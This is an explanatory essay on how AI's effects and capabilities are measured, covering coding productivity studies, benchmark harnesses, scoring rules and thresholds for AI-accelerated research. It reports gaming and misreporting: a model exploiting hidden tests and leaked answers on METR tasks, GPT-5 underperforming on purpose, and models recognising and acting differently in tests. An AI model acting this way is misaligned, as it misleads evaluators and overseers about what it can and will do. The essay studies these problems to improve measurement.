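In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the metric. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

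Part of that rise may have had other causes, so He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. For example, if an adopter goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the adopter's output has risen by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.2. The estimated effect of AI is then a factor of 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25.

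Their main estimate by this method was a gain of 1.46 times at the level of AI use in April 2026. Only about 12% came when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest built up with use. The size is uncertain because productive developers may use AI more, and because a comparison within each month removes any benefit of AI that all developers shared. They also consider the result an upper bound for the industry, since the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

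The company reached its target in the tenth month. He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had merely produced more pull requests to meet it. Output hardly changed when the company announced the target, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. These checks are good evidence against deliberate gaming, but larger pull requests could contain wordier code, as Becker and colleagues had warned. He and colleagues accept that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

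The metric also did not capture a change in how the company reviewed code. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. On these figures, the number of pull requests without human review rose about ninefold. AI reviewers covered 84% by the end. A merged pull request in 2026 was therefore weaker evidence than one in 2024 that a person had checked the code.

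Merged changes were no more likely than before to need reversing, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a team that checks changes less closely may find fewer faults, and some faults take years to cause trouble.

Elsewhere, the effect of AI use on review varies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. People there still reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no detectable AI use. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted each contributor appropriately, so it seems to come from a few very active people. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had received no outside review or comment.

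### From more code to more releases

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, from individual lines to releases, the packaged versions they publish. The study compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active in the same week a year earlier.

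The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes. Interactive agents write code alongside the developer, while autonomous agents take a task and work alone. The totals come from unrounded figures.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
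| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +25% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

Without autonomous agents, commits rose by 145% and releases by 30%, which is a large gap. People often quote the 30% alongside a 180% increase in coding activity, but the 180% includes autonomous agents and the 30% doesn't, because these agents can't publish releases themselves. The totals also add up estimates from different groups of developers, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 while others adopted agents in 2025, so they don't describe any one developer's experience.

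Demirer and colleagues checked whether people simply adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Subscribing to a paid GitHub plan without AI features had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a rise of about 23%. Commits rose much more after people adopted interactive agents.

They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. With the values they fitted to the autocomplete data, it comes to

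output = (0.75 × previous stage⁻³ + 0.25 × human work⁻³)^(−1/3),

where both inputs equal 1 before AI arrives. If the previous stage doubles its output and people do no more work than before, this stage produces 43% more. Even unlimited output from the previous stage would raise it by only 59%. The same loss occurs again at the next stage. The model is highly simplified, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, but it fits autocomplete well. Interactive agents produced more pull requests than it predicts, which makes sense if they also help with the later stages.

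The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of final output. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year if each contains twice as many improvements, so some of the missing gain may be in larger releases. Most software that companies write for their own use is never released publicly.

### Novices in the laboratory

The evidence on whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory comes mainly from one randomised trial, which Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. They gave some of the 153 novices access to mid-2025 AI models, and 5.2% of that group completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without access.

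These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the groups differed by one person. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial is consistent with AI making novices much less likely to succeed, having no effect, or nearly tripling their chances. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have had about a one in four chance of detecting it. The result is evidence against those models having a very large effect on novices, but it does not rule out a smaller effect that would still be dangerous.

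Completing the whole sequence is a good outcome metric because an attacker would need every step to work, but so few novices complete it that the completion rate provides little information. If a sequence has three steps, each with a 40% chance of success, the chance of completing it is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If AI raises one step to 60%, that chance rises only to 9.6%, a difference that a trial of 153 people would usually miss. If everyone attempted that step separately, the same trial would detect the improvement about 70% of the time. Measuring individual steps would show earlier whether models are becoming more helpful, although a novice with AI could still fail at a step that requires manual skill.

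The result suggests that a model's score on written biology questions poorly predicts what a beginner can do in the lab with the model's help. It doesn't contradict the gains in Anthropic's trials with experts, because the participants and tasks were different.

### App stores, and whether anyone uses the software

App stores provide a market test of AI coding tools. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps from outside the largest technology companies and measured how much people used them in their first three months. New apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and Google's Play Store recovered from a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

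Use of new apps did not rise with their supply. Total ratings or downloads for each month's new apps stayed flat or fell. The share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have brought consumers little benefit. They can't tell whether the apps are poor or people fail to find them, since room in search rankings and users' attention don't grow with the number of apps. An app with few users can still be valuable. Someone who builds one for their own family may benefit from it a great deal, and would never have paid a programmer to make it. Downloads measure only whether software reached a wide public, so they can miss benefits like this.

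### Revenue, adoption and price

Some people measure AI capability by companies' sales, reasoning that customers wouldn't pay for models that don't work. Sales have advantages over test scores, because customers try the models on their own problems and no developer can leak the questions into the training data. But a company's revenue is the number of customers multiplied by average use per customer and the price per unit of use, and all three can change for reasons other than capability.

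Revenue can grow much faster than results, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose roughly 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Anthropic's models improved in that period, but the customer was also pushing its staff to use AI, and it retired Cursor, a rival tool, in February 2026. Some of Anthropic's added revenue was therefore business that Cursor lost. Revenue also depends on supply, since an AI company without enough computing power can't serve every customer who wants to pay. If a competitor halves its prices, an AI company's revenue may fall even while its models improve.

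Adoption seems simpler, but the figure depends heavily on what one counts.

| Measure of adoption | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software professionals who use AI, 2025 | 90% | Google survey cited by He and colleagues |
| Pull requests labelled as written by AI at one company, 2026 | about 90% | He and colleagues |
| Python functions by US programmers that AI wrote | 29% | Daniotti and colleagues |
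| Pull requests with traceable AI use in 224 organisations | 17% | *Comprehension Audits* |
| Public GitHub commits signed or written by Claude Code, early 2026 | over 5% | Demirer and colleagues |

These figures are compatible. A developer who asks AI one question a week counts as a user but writes almost all their own code, and many people save AI's code under their own names. High adoption can also go with small gains. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the 29% share raised code output by 3.6%.

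Employers can raise adoption of AI tools by requiring staff to use them. He et al. mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, dismissed engineers who wouldn't. Access, price and fashion also affect adoption, and people may adopt a tool without checking its work closely. In a survey by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor revisions. The outputs may have been good, but Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing doesn't directly measure quality, and found no consistent relationship between editing and time saved.

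A change in a survey question's wording can also look like a change in adoption. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. It then broadened the question to cover any business function. Suppose 10% of firms use AI in production and another 7% use it only for other purposes, such as writing advertisements. The measured rate would rise from 10% to 17% even if no firm had started using AI. Rather than join the two series, analysts should start a new baseline with the new question, or ask some firms both questions and estimate the difference.

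Price per completed task comes closer to capability, because it combines what a model costs with how often it succeeds. If attempts are independent and somebody checks each one, the average cost of a success is

(price of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate.

Suppose an old model charges $2 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time, and checking each attempt costs $10. A completed task then costs $48 on average. A better model that charges $4 per attempt but succeeds half the time lowers this to $28. If its developer then halves the price to win customers, the cost falls to $24 with no change in capability. Cheaper chips or a subsidy from investors could have the same effect. If the customer stops checking, the apparent cost falls to $4, but the customer no longer knows which tasks the model completed.

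The definition of "completed" also has to stay the same. Spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold at He and colleagues' company. This doesn't show that AI became far less efficient, because developers moved from light use of AI to having it write most of their code, pull requests got larger, and some of the spending replaced spending on Cursor. A useful price metric would fix a set of tasks and a standard of acceptance, and report the effect of price cuts separately from that of higher success rates.

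### Telling a bad test from a bottleneck or an old model

A bad test gives a misleading score even for the work it grades. This explains at least part of the gap between SWE-bench Verified scores and maintainers' judgments, because METR had the same solutions judged both ways. A newer model might write code that more maintainers accept, but the automatic grader would still not check for style and some kinds of damage to other code. Better grading would reduce this gap without any change to the models. Some of the gap also comes from a difference in working conditions, since the models were allowed only one attempt. Letting them respond to reviews would show how much.

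A test can be accurate and people can still get little extra from the model if the bottleneck is outside the tested task. The doubled load on reviewers and the small rise in releases fit this explanation. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that companies could move people to later stages of development, such as merging and maintaining software. It would be strong evidence of a bottleneck if a company did this and its releases then caught up with its coding. If releases stayed flat, the extra code may not have been worth much. Either explanation could account for flat app downloads, as could a shortage of users' attention, which no software company can fix.

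A model's age is the hardest factor to separate from the others. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains were stable with the first models and rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that better models made the difference, although these developers were also gaining experience. A study by He and colleagues looked for similar jumps at their own company but couldn't isolate them. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, a month without a new model, they found an effect as large as for the real releases. Developers were using AI more every month, so both experience and better models could explain the rise.

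The METR slowdown probably reflected both old models and a difficult setting. In He and colleagues' data, which run to April 2026, projects from before 2022 still gained only 12% after adopting AI, which was not statistically significant, while newer projects gained 44%. Better models had therefore not removed the disadvantage of old code, although the older projects also used different programming languages, which could explain part of the gap.

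All three explanations remain possible for the laboratory trial. The final measure was too insensitive, physical skill may have held novices back whatever advice they received, and the models were from mid-2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. A new trial that tested only a newer model would leave the cause of any improvement unclear, because the participants and instructors would also be different. A more informative trial would randomly assign novices to a mid-2025 model, a current one or no AI, and record every step.

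## What else moves a test score

Comparing a test with real use requires knowing the model's test score, which can be hard to establish. On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark. Nobody had retrained the model between the two runs. Most of the difference came from the harness, the software around the model. A score can also depend on the rule for counting cheating, whether the model recognises the test, and errors in the questions.

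### The software around the model

The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models.

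| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures are the best in each column, so they also come from different effort settings. When effort is equal, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. Effort hardly matters with the adapter, because every score is close to the ceiling. It matters a great deal in the Standard harness, where a little reasoning produced a lower score than none. Albayaydh and colleagues mention a similar result from another set of agent tests, in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

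ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the comparable figure because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. It uses the adapter separately to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for testing with those features in July, after staff looked into the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent use both settings, so the higher figure is probably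 the better guide to what customers get.

Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other can mislead. The 99.9% comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Many reports set it beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That 55-point rise is very large, but the mixed comparison made it look like 92 points. Older trends can have the same problem. Albayaydh and colleagues report a rise from about 14% to 61.7% in eighteen months on WebArena, a test of web browsing, but the later score came from a specialised business harness, so the rise doesn't measure better models alone.

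The usual remedy is to test every model with the same harness. This may still favour some models, because a model that learned to work with its past reasoning available will lose more points when the harness removes it. Adding a constant to the scores can't correct for the harness either, since the gain from the adapter varied so much even for Astra alone. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results with clear labels. For a test of dangerous abilities, the lower score could be falsely reassuring, since a capable attacker would choose the better harness.

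Comparisons with people also depend on the harness. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run code, and the model built maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. The human testers had no coding tools or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize describes those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### Three ways to count cheating

METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

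When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

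METR's standard rule is to mark such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gives over 270 hours.

An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different answers. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each length.

| Human time | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If left out | If it succeeds |
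|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 4 | 3 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10% | 20% | 60% |

Under the first rule, the success rate falls to 50% between 4 and 16 hours, at roughly 8 hours. Under the second, it is exactly 50% at 16 hours. Under the third, the model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, so the tester has to extrapolate. The rate falls ten points each time the task length quadruples, which puts the horizon at 256 hours, four times the length of the longest task in the test. The results under the three rules differ most on long tasks because this model cheats most on them, and a strong model's horizon depends on its results on long tasks.

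METR considers none of its three estimates robust. The estimate above 270 hours is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. The 71-hour estimate rests on too little data, because leaving out the cheating runs removed every result for several of the most informative long tasks. The 11.3-hour estimate has the narrowest interval, but it counts every cheating run as a failure, even though the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as a success.

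METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats, so a clearer rule against looking for the hidden tests might change the measured horizon even if the model's ability stayed the same.

Reporting the result under several rules, as METR did, is better than publishing one figure and hiding the choice of rule. But readers still don't know which figure to believe, and the highest here is about 24 times the lowest. Somebody who wants working software should count cheating as failure, because the work wasn't done. Finding out what the model could do if it tried requires a new run with the loopholes closed, and a capable model may find others.

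METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers measure it by asking the model, by reading its written reasoning, or by examining its internal activity.

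In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations came from tests or from real use. They summarised the answers as an AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models they tested.

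The table adds three results from 2026 and the 2025 results that Li and colleagues collected. The news site Forkast reported the two GPT figures, which come from tests by Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. The Mythos figure comes from *Section 4a*, which summarises Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests).

| Year | Model | What researchers measured | Result |
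|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Best of nine leading models | Telling tests from real use when asked | AUROC 0.83 |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Written reasoning about being in a test | up to a third of runs |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same, from early to late in training | 20% to 80% |
| 2026 | 12 models | Telling tests from real use when asked | AUROC 0.76 to 0.89 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 (a test version) | Stated awareness of an alignment test | 43% of samples |
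| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Stated awareness of an alignment test | 16% of samples |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs of suspecting a test | about 29% of audit records |

These rows don't show a trend because the tests and measures differ. Even two measures of the same model can disagree. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this model stated its awareness more often than other recent Claude models, while data from the auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite.

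The fall from 43% to 16% is also hard to interpret because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal activity of six open models on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference as a direction and measured how far each new prompt moved the model along it. At the best layer of each model, this separated test questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did. Some of the separation may reflect style, since questions from an honesty test don't read like ordinary chats. Still, a model's failure to mention a test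 is weak evidence that it takes the test for real use.

METR raises a similar worry about bad behaviour in general. It might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults than GPT-5.6 Sol, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

### Why safety scores suffer more

If a model knows that a request for help with a crime comes from a tester, it can refuse that request and still grant a real one. Knowing that it is being tested doesn't help a model solve a mathematics problem, unless it remembers the answer.

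Suppose a model gives harmful help in 10% of relevant real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 5%. If the next version recognises 80%, they will measure 2%. The problem will seem to have more than halved, although users get harmful help as often as before.

A model can also distort its ability scores. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes did badly on purpose to keep anyone from removing abilities it needed for a longer-term goal. On a test of dangerous abilities, this would make the model look less dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues point out that recognizing a test can also lower safety scores, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may misbehave on the grounds that its actions have no real consequences.

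Researchers can test how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing the internal signal for that recognition. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, and the blogger thezvi quotes the result in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic concluded that the model may help with misuse more often in real use than in its tests. It also offered a less worrying explanation, that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. In that case, the model would do the same with real users, and suppressing the signal would have damaged a useful skill.

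The experiment also has a technical weakness that could make it understate the effect of recognition. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that its method made the model say less about tests, but often had little effect on awareness that the model did not state. Heidari and colleagues found that pushing models towards the test end of the direction they studied made the models mention tests more often. Pushing the other way didn't consistently make mentions rarer, partly because they were already rare. Strong pushes also made some models produce empty or broken answers.

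For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about how a grader would score the answer, again with seemingly modest effects on behaviour. The evidence so far suggests that recognising a test distorts some safety scores by a moderate amount. But modest average effects offer little reassurance about rare, serious acts. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested that the evaluator didn't trust its own results.

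The most promising remedy is to compare tests with behaviour in deployment, as OpenAI does when it replays real conversations with a new model. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI says this method is limited because users' requests change over time and it is difficult to recreate all the settings in which people use a model. A replay also can't cover situations no earlier model has faced, which may include the most dangerous ones.

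Li and colleagues found that every model they tested rated conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The effect remained when they replaced the last answer with a new one, as a replay does, and when they replaced the last nine messages. The original writer still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the records seemed. Li and colleagues therefore advise using real conversations from the same family of models, which OpenAI can do but an outside tester often can't. They also want developers to publish how recognisable each safety test is beside its result, so that readers can give less weight to results from tests that are easy to recognise.

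### Wrong questions and leaked answers

Errors in the questions can raise or lower a score. METR's study of maintainers found that SWE-bench Verified accepts code that projects would reject. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark also rejects code that works.

OpenAI audited the 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function with a name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

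OpenAI had picked the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the 500. If all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model had reached 80.9%, which would leave almost no room to measure progress.

GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, and in one, its reasoning drew on later release notes for the software it was repairing. To check whether problems had leaked into training data, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers for up to 15 turns per problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. This shows that leaks happened, but OpenAI's test didn't measure how many points they added.

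OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the other 445 may include more broken tasks.

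If 27.4% of tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 72.6%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark, or at least 14.4% if the engineers' count is right. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original code.

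Test makers usually guard against leaks by keeping questions private, but private questions can still contain errors. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, keeps all but twelve of its problems private, and Epoch AI badly underestimated how many had errors. It once reported errors in about 1 problem in 20, based on a second review of a random sample, and later used 10% as a cautious assumption. In May 2026, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a review with AI help flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a review in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338.

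Corrections to FrontierMath raised models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same, according to Epoch AI posts reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Someone choosing between two models would therefore have lost little by using the old version. But if someone had attached a consequence to a fixed score, the corrections could have moved a model past that score without any improvement in the model.

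A developer may also have access to a benchmark's private questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for and owns 300 FrontierMath questions, and can see the questions and solutions except for a set of 50 held back. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but rival developers don't have the same access. Keeping questions private also means that fewer mathematicians can spot mistakes in them, whereas anyone can inspect SWE-bench's public tasks.

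A corrected benchmark, like a reworded survey question, needs a new baseline. Albayaydh and colleagues argue that readers should separate real gains in ability from corrections of earlier measurement errors. Epoch AI has done this for some notable models by scoring them on the corrected problems, but that works only while somebody can still run the old models.

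## Attributing faster AI progress to AI itself

Rescoring old models on corrected questions gives a consistent trend but doesn't show why a trend has become steeper. Safeguards at three leading developers depend partly on the reason, because each developer has set a threshold for when AI speeds up AI development. Faster progress would leave less time to understand each new model and build defences against it. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system would design and train its own successor without human help.

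To apply such a threshold, a developer has to measure how fast its models are improving and estimate how fast they would have improved without help from AI. The estimate is harder because the developer may also have hired more researchers and bought more computing power over the same months, and either could have sped up progress.

### What the companies' thresholds require

Anterola and colleagues set out the wording of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The table summarises it.

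| | Anthropic (April 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Double the rate | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time | "Substantially accelerating" |
| Compared with | The rate expected without significant AI contributions | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
| Duration | As much progress in one year as in two ordinary ones | Several months | Not stated |
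| Cause | Plausibly due in large part to automated research or engineering | The model causes the improvement | Use of the model results in the acceleration |

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would have to take only four weeks. Google DeepMind gives no number, so the company must decide what counts as substantial. Anthropic's version is the most explicit about confounders. It excludes acceleration that comes from more staff, more computing power or general productivity, and it also depends on whether the trend could lead to still faster progress if it continued. But it requires only that the attribution be plausible, and Anthropic can act on a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

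Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report. Zinner (2026) says in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the test in November was still a doubling in the pace of improvement.

Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose that in an ordinary year a company triples its computing power for training, and better methods make each unit three times as useful. Together, these changes multiply the effective scale of training by nine. Achieving two years of such progress in one would multiply it by 81. If computing power still only tripled, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of progress in methods (3 × 3 × 3). In this example, AI would have to triple the pace of research on methods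 to double the pace of progress overall.

### One rule for all three

Anterola and colleagues looked for a single rule that all three companies had already implicitly accepted. They compared the thresholds by extra progress, meaning the progress a company makes beyond what the old trend would have given it. If a company moves at k times its usual rate for m months, then

extra progress = (k − 1) × m months of ordinary progress.

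Anthropic's doubled rate of progress, sustained for a year, gives (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of progress beyond the baseline. OpenAI's fivefold rate, sustained for three months, gives (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months too. This result holds whether capability grows linearly or exponentially. But it assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means three and that the two companies' baselines are equal, although Anthropic's earlier policy referred to 2018–2024 and OpenAI's refers to 2024 alone.

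They chose OpenAI's version as the common minimum, because a model that meets it has to be more advanced. Their rule compares a company's new model with an earlier one on a capability index:

rate = (new score − earlier score) / years between the releases.

A company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times its baseline rate and the two releases are at least three months apart.

The baseline has to stay fixed. Suppose progress gets 50% faster every year and the company always compares it with the year before. The ratio will be 1.5 every time, so it will never cross a threshold of two or five. After four years, though, progress will be about five times as fast as at the start (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

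The two thresholds imply the same extra progress but can give different results. A company that moved at three times its baseline for a year would gain 24 extra months, twice what Anthropic's wording requires, yet never trigger the fivefold rule. Anterola and colleagues intend the rule as a minimum requirement, and companies may set stricter thresholds, but a fivefold threshold misses moderate acceleration however long it lasts.

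### The example of Claude Mythos Preview

The paper applies the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines many benchmarks into one score, so harder tests can be added as older ones saturate. Anthropic selects its own benchmarks, and its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
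| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 152 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 161 |

Opus 4.6 came out less than three months before Mythos Preview, so the rule goes back to Opus 4.5, 134 days earlier:

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.58 points a year.

For the baseline, the paper takes the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 357 days apart:

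(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.36 points a year.

The ratio is 2.66. Both gains happen to be 16 points, so the ratio simply compares 357 days with 134.

Mythos Preview meets Anthropic's speed requirement of twice the baseline but not OpenAI's of five times, so the result depends on the thresholds' other clauses. At 2.66 times the baseline for 134 days, Anthropic gained about seven months of extra progress, short of the 12 that both thresholds imply. It would have reached 12 by keeping up that pace for a little over seven months. Anthropic could also have declared its threshold met in April by predicting that the pace would last. Even then, it would have had to judge whether AI was plausibly responsible for the faster progress, which the index cannot show.

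The ratio is imprecise because Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart. If each of the four scores could be off by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.4, still between the two thresholds. Such errors affect the annual rate more over short intervals. A two-point error in the gain changes the rate by about 5 points over 134 days, but by 12 points over the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Measured over those 61 days, the ratio is 3.29.

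Other metrics may give a different result. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reported that Opus 4.6's time horizon, as measured by METR, was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate but well within the margin of error. This metric can no longer show whether newer models are above the trend, because they complete nearly all the tasks in the test. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

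### Separating AI from the other causes

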